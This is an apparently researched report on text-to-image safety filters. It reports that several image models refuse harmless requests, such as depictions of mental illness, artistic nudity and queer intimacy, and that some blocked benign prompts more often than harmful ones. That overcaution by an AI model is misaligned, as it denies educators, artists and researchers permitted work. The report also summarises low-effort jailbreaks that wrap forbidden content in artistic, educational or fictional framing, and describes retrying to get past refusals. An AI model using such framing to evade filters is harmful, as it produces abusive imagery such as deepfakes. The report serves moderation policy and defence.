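An attacker may not need a program. *Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks Against Text-to-Image Safety Filters*, from April 2026, tests five ways of using ordinary language to place forbidden content in an apparently innocent setting, such as art or education. The researchers tried the same approaches on the public versions of Gemini and three other services, with default settings.

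| Service | Least successful approach | Most successful approach | Average of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 50% | 71% | 59% |
| Sora | 49% | 74% | 61% |
| Grok | 54% | 74% | 63% |
| Qwen | 51% | 69% | 58% |

The same approach worked best on all four services, so an attacker who discovers it on one can expect it to work on the others. An attacker may therefore have practised on another service before sending a provider their first query.

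These people would also get few strikes. Even if a service recorded a strike for every failed attempt, an account banned after five strikes would produce about 5 pictures at a 49% success rate and 14 at 74%.

On Stable Diffusion, where the researchers could compare methods directly, the five approaches succeeded with 43% to 74% of prompts, according to one detector. SneakyPrompt succeeded with 35%, and the best automated attack with 84%. An automated search can do better, but a person with no technical skills can get much of the same result.

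The success rates may overstate the harm, because the researchers judged the images using safety detectors and their own inspection. A nude statue might count as a success in the study but be allowed under a provider's rules.

### Shared prompts and fast patches

Once somebody has found a working prompt, others can copy it. Online communities often share such prompts, according to the low-effort study, and Storm-2139 gave its customers detailed instructions. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that guides to getting round Grok's limits were circulating publicly in June 2026. Dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician were still accessible on Grok's website that week, but some may have been older than the guides, so they don't show how well the guides worked.

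When an attacker shares a working prompt, other people can use it without repeating the search that found it. That search brought the attacker refusals, strikes and perhaps the loss of several accounts, while the others start with no violations. If the copied prompt fails once, they can try it again.

The provider's best response is a patch, meaning a change to its filters that stops the shared prompt from working. Suppose that ten people use a prompt on the first day and that the number doubles every day. If each person uses it once, the total after T days is:

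total uses = 10(2^T − 1)

If finding the prompt cost $33, as in the earlier worked example, the cost per use falls quickly:

| Provider blocks the prompt after | Total uses | Search cost per use |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 70 | $0.47 |
| 7 days | 1,270 | $0.03 |
| 10 days | 10,230 | $0.003 |

A patch on the third day prevents more than 99% of the uses that would have occurred by the tenth day. Real growth would eventually slow down, but a few days can still matter a lot. Grok generated an estimated total of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, so each day of delay allowed about 200,000 more.

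A provider has to find a prompt before it can patch it. If the prompt is shared openly, the provider's staff can find it by reading the same forums and guides as the attackers. Microsoft, for example, monitored the channels where Storm-2139's members talked. A popular prompt may also stand out in the provider's records, because many unrelated accounts send nearly the same text within a short time. Harmless prompts can spread in the same way, so the provider would still have to look at the pictures they produce.

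The quickest patch blocks specific wording, but a user may get round it by changing a few words. After X said it would no longer allow images of real people in revealing clothing, Conger and colleagues found that Grok rarely put women in bikinis but still put them in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. As described earlier, Mindgard had a similar experience with ChatGPT.

A provider can make a broader patch by training its image checker on the pictures that the shared prompt produced. The checker may then catch the same picture even if a different prompt produces it. This takes longer and may block more harmless pictures, so the provider could block the exact wording first and improve the checker later.

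When a hosted generator is patched to block a prompt, the patch applies to every user at once, so everyone who copied that prompt needs a new one. If prompts prepared offline also fail, somebody has to search for a working one on the live service and risk new strikes.

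## What do these measures cost legitimate users?

Most legitimate users lose little to these measures, but people who work on sensitive subjects can lose many of their requests and sometimes their accounts. When a request is wrongly flagged, the user doesn't get the picture and has to spend time rewording the prompt. If the provider also counts the flag as a strike, the user moves closer to a ban. The user can't tell from an opaque refusal how to avoid the next one.

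### How often do generators refuse harmless requests?

Outsiders can estimate false flags by sending prompts they consider harmless and counting the refusals. For *OVERT*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write prompts that look dangerous but are not, such as one for a tutorial on destroying buildings with fireworks in the video game Minecraft. They kept 4,600 prompts in nine categories and tested five systems on a sample of them. The table gives the share of the sample that four of the systems refused.

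| Category | Imagen 3 | DALL-E 3, API | DALL-E 3, ChatGPT | FLUX1.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy of individuals | 36.0% | 7.5% | 88.0% | 14.5% |
| Privacy of organisations | 17.5% | 22.0% | 91.0% | 3.0% |
| Copyright | 9.5% | 5.5% | 47.0% | 3.0% |
| Discrimination | 13.0% | 11.0% | 28.0% | 34.5% |
| Self-harm | 18.0% | 9.0% | 10.0% | 35.0% |
| Sexual content | 68.0% | 34.0% | 36.5% | 62.0% |
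| Illegal activities | 48.0% | 42.5% | 74.0% | 72.5% |
| Unethical or unsafe acts | 19.5% | 20.0% | 57.0% | 12.5% |
| Violence | 32.5% | 15.0% | 34.0% | 86.5% |
| Average | 29.1% | 18.5% | 51.7% | 35.9% |

An ordinary user would see far fewer refusals than the study found, because the researchers kept only prompts that another model had tended to refuse. They also ran FLUX at its strictest safety setting. All of the models tested are now old. The "harmless" label is fairly reliable, since people who checked a sample from each category agreed with it more than 92% of the time.

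The fifth system, Stable Diffusion 3.5 with a separate image checker, refused only 2% of the harmless prompts, but also only 3% of a matching set of harmful ones. In general, the systems that responded more safely to harmful prompts also refused more harmless ones.

Prompts about illegal activities broke this pattern. ChatGPT refused 74% of the harmless prompts and 67% of their harmful counterparts, while FLUX refused 72.5% and 58.4%. For example, a video-game scene about planning smuggling routes led to a refusal, while a realistic picture of smugglers at work did not. If a service gave strikes for refusals like these, people asking for harmless pictures would collect strikes faster than people asking for harmful ones.

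Newer filters still struggle with such prompts. *When Guidance Becomes a Guard* (October 2026) describes a filter that stops a forbidden picture while the generator is drawing it. The paper reports that the filter still wrongly flags harmless look-alikes, even after the researchers adapted it with 200 OVERT prompts.

Recent commercial models differ widely in how often they return no image for milder requests. In *IMPLICIT-Bench*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied stereotypes by requesting everyday scenes, such as a person sprinting on a track, without stating the person's race, religion or other attributes. Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21.2% of the requests, while OpenAI's GPT Image 2 returned none for 0.3%. Most of the missing images were for scenes built around stereotypes about race, religion or profession. The researchers did not measure false flags, and some failures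 may have had other causes.

People sometimes disagree about whether a refusal is a mistake. In *Physiognomy Revisited*, Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2026) asked two models to make AI-generated faces look gay or straight and of a particular race. OpenAI's gpt-image-1-mini refused between 17% and 30% of the requests, depending on the set of faces, even after five tries each. Google's Gemini refused about 0.1% or less. The OpenAI model refused requests with "gay" more often than requests with "straight". A provider could reasonably refuse to draw a stereotype of a gay person, but an objection to stereotypes should apply to both kinds of request.

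Many well-known cases are no longer current. In September 2023, 404 Media's *Et Tu, Bing?* reported that Microsoft's Bing Image Creator blocked prompts for "Julius Caesar", including one of him petting a cat. It accepted "Caesar" alone, as well as the more violent emperors Nero and Caligula. Users also reported blocks for "American flag" and for pictures of geese. Microsoft replied that it might block prompts that could be harmful even if users did not see them that way, and that it would adjust the tool as it received feedback.

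### The chance of a wrongful ban

An occasional false flag is a nuisance, but several can close an account. Suppose a user sends 500 harmless requests a month and the provider bans anyone who gets seven flags in a month. Let f be the false-flag rate, and assume for now that false flags strike at random. The chance of a ban in any one month is then:

P(ban) = 1 − Σ C(500, k) · f^k · (1 − f)^(500 − k), summed over k = 0 to 6

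Here C(500, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 500 requests the service flags. The sum gives the chance of six flags or fewer.

| False-flag rate | Average false flags a month | Chance of a ban within the month |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5 | About 1 in a million |
| 0.3% | 1.5 | About 1 in 1,100 |
| 1% | 5 | 24% |
| 2% | 10 | 87% |
| 5% | 25 | Over 99.99% |

At a false-flag rate of 1%, the user expects five false flags a month, so seven is only slightly bad luck. At 0.1%, the user expects one every two months, and seven in the same month would be extremely unlikely. Cutting the rate by a factor of ten therefore makes a wrongful ban more than 200,000 times less likely.

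Human review can also reduce wrongful bans. According to OpenAI's *DSA Transparency Report* for 2024, the individual violations that may lead to account termination typically come from manual review by trained staff. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of a legitimate user's requests, and reviewers reject nine in ten of those flags before they become strikes, only 0.1% of the requests lead to a strike. The user's monthly chance of a ban then falls from 24% to about one in a million.

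Retries have the opposite effect. Suppose the false-flag rate is 0.1%, but a user who is falsely flagged tries three more wordings, and the service flags those too. Each mistake then produces four strikes, so two mistakes in a month are enough for a ban. The chance of that is about 9%.

### Why some users carry most of the risk

False flags also cluster by subject, so someone who makes sex-education leaflets may see them every week, while someone who makes birthday cards may never see one. If one in ten of an educator's prompts resembles those in OVERT's sexual category, and the service refuses half of these, the educator's false-flag rate is 5%. Under the seven-flag rule, the educator would almost certainly lose their account within a month.

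An average rate can hide such people. If 1% of users have a false-flag rate of 5% and the other 99% have a rate of about 0.05%, the average is still 0.1%, which seemed safe in the table. But nearly everyone in the small group would lose their account in the first month, so the provider would ban about 1% of its honest users instead of one in a million.

Mental health is one subject that seems to attract false flags. *Biased AI generated images of mental illness* compares prompts about mental and physical illness. It reports that DALL-E 3 refused to draw a person with a severe mental illness, and that Microsoft's Designer refused a realistic picture of a psychiatric ward. Neither restricted any of the prompts about physical illness, and Midjourney drew everything. Newer models can still have this problem. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), a test of AI tools for making interactive stories,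 records that GPT Image 2 refused to draw a map for an escape from a mental hospital.

Artists who depict bodies or intimacy face similar trouble. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024) tested three classifiers on artistic nudes. The classifiers had difficulty distinguishing art from pornography using only the image, even after further training, and their accuracy varied with artistic style and gender. An image checker built on such a classifier would flag some artists more often than others.

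*Un-Straightening Generative AI* (Taylor, DeVrio and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop the researchers held with queer artists. One participant asked DALL-E 3 for images of "intimacy" 24 times, and its moderation system blocked five of the attempts. The artist laid the other 19 pictures over a photograph of two men kissing at a protest and left gaps for the five refusals. One person's attempts don't establish a rate for queer artists in general. At the same rate of refusal, though, this artist would reach seven flags after about 34 attempts, possibly in one afternoon.

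Researchers have found related problems in text models. *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026) cites a study in which moderation made chatbots less useful to minority comedians because it suppressed material by and about marginalised groups. Legitimate users may need a word or image because of the same sensitive content that triggers a filter. A comedian may have to use an insult to joke about it, and a nurse needs to show a wound to teach people how to dress it.

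### Guessing at the reason

When a refusal gives no reason, the obvious responses are to try again or reword the prompt. Trying again sometimes works. In tests by Datta and colleagues, the OpenAI model refused some requests on one attempt and accepted the identical requests on another. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* reports that repeating a prompt also got past some refusals across the tools tested, while others required adding that the content was fictitious.

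After a refusal, an honest user may reword the prompt much as an attacker would. The low-effort attacks described earlier placed forbidden content in artistic or educational settings, and an honest illustrator might add the same kind of context because it is true. A provider that sees only a refused prompt, two retries and a new sentence about fiction can't easily tell which person wrote them. OpenAI lists circumventing security or access restrictions among its reasons for deactivating accounts, so a user who rewords a prompt after a false flag may worry about appearing to break a second rule.

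Rewording a refused prompt can also lead to another refusal or a picture of something else. Cheng and colleagues had a language model rewrite harmless prompts by adding a safe context or replacing sensitive words. For prompts about illegal activities, ChatGPT's refusals fell from 74% to 3%, but only 44% of the rewritten prompts kept their original meaning. For prompts about sexual content, refusals fell from 36.5% to 7%, and 66.2% of the rewritten prompts kept their meaning. FLUX still refused more than 40% of the rewritten prompts in each category.

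### Do explanations help?

The best evidence on explanations comes from Reddit, a discussion site where volunteer moderators remove posts that break their communities' rules. In *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, Jhaver, Appling and colleagues (2019) surveyed 907 people a few hours after moderators had removed their posts. Only 18% agreed that the removal was appropriate, and 37% did not understand the reason for it. The researchers concluded that helpful feedback is worth the extra effort because people then see the moderators as fairer and are more willing to post again.

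Explanations also seem to affect what people do next. *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, 2019) analysed 32 million Reddit posts and found that users who received explanations were less likely to have later posts removed. Explanations from automated accounts worked about as well as those from people, so an image service might get the same benefit by automating them.

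A newer study, described by the University of Florida's Warrington College of Business, followed about 10,000 Reddit users through more than 99,000 posts. After having a post removed, users broke fewer rules and wrote posts that others rated more highly. Both effects were stronger when users received a reason or guidelines. The college contrasts removals with bans, which stop a person from posting and often provoke resentment and defiance.

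Explanations do not always help. In *Who, Why, and How*, Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026) examined 11.8 million moderation events on Reddit from 2021 to 2025. Users were most likely to keep posting within the rules after a notice from an automated account. Long explanations reduced resistance after routine violations but could backfire after serious ones. The study was not a controlled experiment, so users who received long explanations may have differed from the others in ways the researchers could not observe.

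These results are also hard to apply to attackers. Zhou and colleagues point out that users who keep participating after an explanation may have accepted the rules or learned to get round them. On an image service, an attacker who had learned to avoid the filter would also have fewer flagged requests, so a fall in violations would not prove that explanations had made the service safer.

Explaining refusals may help legitimate users mainly by reducing their frustration. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, had 599 people rate answers from an AI system that never refused, refused occasionally or refused often. Only some refusals gave a reason. Reasons made people more satisfied when refusals were occasional, but not when they were frequent. On average, people were happier with a false answer than with a refusal, although they recognised that the false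 answer was less accurate.

Those refusals were due to a lack of reliable information rather than safety concerns, and people may react differently to a message that implies they broke a rule. If the result carries over to safety refusals, giving a reason would satisfy the maker of birthday cards, who gets one refusal a year, but the sex educator needs a filter that makes fewer mistakes.

Participants in the study *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) widely agreed that a lack of transparency erodes users' trust, but several mentioned platforms' fear that openness helps bad actors manipulate the system. Secrecy also makes it harder for experts and the public to give feedback. For example, an artist who receives only "request refused" can't report that the service keeps misclassifying her red paint as blood.

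### Researchers who lose their accounts

Some legitimate users deliberately send forbidden requests to test whether the filters work, and their queries can look exactly like an attacker's. Midjourney suspended the artist Reid Southen while he was testing its image generator. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), which Southen co-authored, cites his work with the scientist Gary Marcus when it warns that companies have suspended researchers without notice, justification or a chance to appeal.

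The risk of suspension can affect even users who have never been suspended. Longpre and colleagues describe researchers who delay or narrow their work because they don't know what will get them banned. Some may test milder attacks on text instead of more disturbing ones on images, which would leave image generators less thoroughly tested. This evidence is informal, since it comes from discussions among the authors and their colleagues.

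Opaque refusals also make researchers' work harder. When a closed system refuses a request, researchers often cannot tell whether a filter blocked the input, the model itself declined or the app cut off the response. They may therefore report a fault in the wrong part of the system.

Longpre and colleagues propose a safe harbour, meaning a promise not to punish research done in good faith. It has two parts:

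- A legal safe harbour would protect researchers from lawsuits if they followed agreed rules for testing and for reporting what they found.
- A technical safe harbour would protect their accounts from suspension.

An attacker might claim to be a researcher, so someone has to decide who qualifies. The paper suggests that companies let trusted universities or non-profit organisations authorise accounts, or give suspended researchers a transparent way to get their access back. The first option would stop a company from favouring testers who flatter it, but it would help an artist like Southen only if one of those organisations vouched for him. The second is open to everyone, but researchers would lose access before they could appeal.

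### Can users get their accounts back?

OpenAI lets people appeal through a link in the deactivation email or an online form, and in its report for 2024 it says a member of staff reviews the appeals. On June 5, 2026, OpenAI restored access to users it had wrongly suspended, according to a copy of its notice in Pulsetic's *ChatGPT Status · History · Incident #4326* (2026). The incident lasted 2 hours and 42 minutes.

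In *Account Deactivated*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user complained that the company was rejecting appeals without explanation after a fault had closed some accounts. A reply confirmed that a known issue had wrongly deactivated accounts and asked anyone still affected to contact support. If the complaint is accurate, OpenAI rejected appeals from some users whose accounts had been closed by mistake.

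People who use OpenAI's models through another company's app have less recourse, because OpenAI "cannot currently unblock an individual identifier", the code that a developer attaches to each person's requests. Someone it blocked by mistake could remain blocked even after proving their innocence. These blocks currently concern biology and chemistry, so they should seldom affect people who only want to generate images.

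Published figures give little indication of how often image services make such mistakes. A summary of Stability AI's *Annual Integrity Transparency Report* says that the company sent 13 reports to a US child-protection centre in a year, but doesn't give the number of suspensions, appeals or reversals. OpenAI publishes figures for the EU, but its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* says that the company counts warnings as suspensions, so the total overstates how many people lost access.

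Social networks and online shops publish much more, because the EU's Digital Services Act requires it. The European Commission reports that users appealed 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own procedures, and the platforms reversed 30% of them. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) dates this count to February 2026.

In *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, Maynard added up the largest platforms' reports for the second half of 2025 and found that they had reversed their decisions in 39.1% of the 45.3 million complaints with a known outcome. The rate ranged from 9.6% at YouTube to 93.5% at the clothing shop SHEIN. Few people took their complaints to independent dispute bodies, but those bodies decided 85.5% of 7,770 cases against the platform.

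These percentages cover only appealed decisions, and people mostly appeal when they think the platform was wrong, so they are not error rates. If one user in ten appealed and 30% of them won, 3% of all decisions would be known mistakes, and nobody would know how many of the other users had also been right. An image service's reversal rate could be quite different. The figures do show that large companies with long experience of moderation reverse millions of their own decisions on appeal.

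A reviewer also needs to see what the user did. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) says that in the vast majority of disputes about suspended accounts, platforms are unable or unwilling to supply the disputed content. The centre handles social media disputes, but an image service would also be unable to supply the prompts and pictures that led to a ban if it had deleted them.

### What does EU law require?

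The Digital Services Act gives users in the EU rights to reasons and appeals. How much it requires depends on the kind of service:

- A hosting service stores material that users provide. Under Article 17, it must give a clear and specific reason when it removes a user's material, or suspends their access or account, because the material was illegal or broke its terms. It must state the facts it relied on, the rule it applied, whether it used automated tools and how the user can object.
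- An online platform also makes users' material available to the public. Under Article 20, it must offer a free complaints procedure for at least six months after a decision, and it may not leave complaints to automated systems alone. Article 21 lets users take disputes to an independent body. Article 23 requires platforms to suspend people who frequently post clearly illegal material, but only after a warning. Most small companies are exempt from these platform duties.

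An image generator doesn't fit neatly into either group. It stores uploaded photographs as a hosting service does, but it also makes new pictures, most of which stay private. Article 17 applies more naturally to an account ban than to a single refusal, which doesn't remove anything or end the user's access. A provider might therefore be allowed to give opaque refusals but still have to explain a ban.

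Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that systems such as ChatGPT could fall under the Act, but that the Commission would have to examine them case by case, according to a PYMNTS report citing Reuters. OpenAI already includes ChatGPT and its video generator Sora 1 in its reports under the Act. Its list of covered services doesn't include the API, so a developer who loses access to the image models there may have less protection than a ChatGPT user.

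Where the duty to give reasons applies, a ban notice that said only "you broke our rules" would not be enough. The duty does not obviously require the provider to publish its classifier's scores, identify the word that caused a flag or reveal how many strikes lead to a ban.

### Middle courses

A provider can reduce the burden on honest users by naming the category of a refusal while withholding the stage and the score, which attackers want. Attackers usually expect the category and learn little from it. A designer who asks for a map of a hospital and is refused for "self-harm" can see why the service objected and report the mistake. Naming the category would also help the occasional attacker who broke one rule by accident while trying to break another.

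Withholding which filtering stage blocked a request hurts honest users somewhat, because they can't tell when the same prompt might work on a second try. But an attacker gains more from knowing the stage than from being told a category of violation they already expected.

The provider could give fuller details to customers whose identity and work it has checked. OpenAI has a special access programme for life-science customers who need a less restricted model. A similar programme for images could serve hospitals, museums and sex-education publishers, who are likely to be wrongly flagged most often. But many artists don't belong to an institution. Longpre and colleagues report a strong impression among researchers that personal connections improve access to OpenAI's programmes, and artists might face the same problem. Thieves could also steal a verified customer's key, as Storm-2139 did on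 Azure, and receive the fuller details.

Warnings before a ban, which OpenAI sends automatically, reveal little to an attacker, who could guess that the provider was counting violations anyway. They give an honest user a chance to stop, or to object while the account still works. A warning would be more useful if it listed the requests that led to it, so that the user could dispute each one before the next strike.

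Strikes can also expire. On the Reddit community r/changemyview, a third removal within six months brought a temporary ban, according to *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (2019). The next table applies expiry to the user with 500 requests a month, a false-flag rate of 0.1% and a limit of seven flags. The last column shows how many flags an attacker who knew the rule could collect on one account without losing it.

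| When the count restarts | Honest user's chance of a ban within a year | Attacker's safe flags in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Every month | 0.001% | 72 |
| Every three months | 0.4% | 24 |
| Every six months | 7% | 12 |
| Never | 39% | 6 |

A three-month period looks like a reasonable compromise here.

The provider could also judge each account by the share of its requests that are flagged instead of the number. Zhou and colleagues measured Reddit users this way because three removals in six posts suggest something very different from three in 300. If an image service banned accounts only when it had flagged more than 2% of their requests, an attacker with 20 flagged queries would have to send about 1,000 requests to stay within the limit. At $0.04 each, these would cost $40, slightly more than the $33 in the earlier worked example. A busy customer with a false-flag rate of 1% would usually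 be safe. The sex educator with a rate of 5% would not, so this rule doesn't help the people who need it most.

People whose work involves sensitive subjects need someone to review their requests before the provider closes their account. The provider could review only the accounts that reach seven flags in a month, rather than every flag. At a false-flag rate of 0.1%, almost nobody reaches seven by chance, so these accounts will mostly belong to attackers, testers and people who do such work. A reviewer could often tell a sex educator from an attacker by reading the requests in order.
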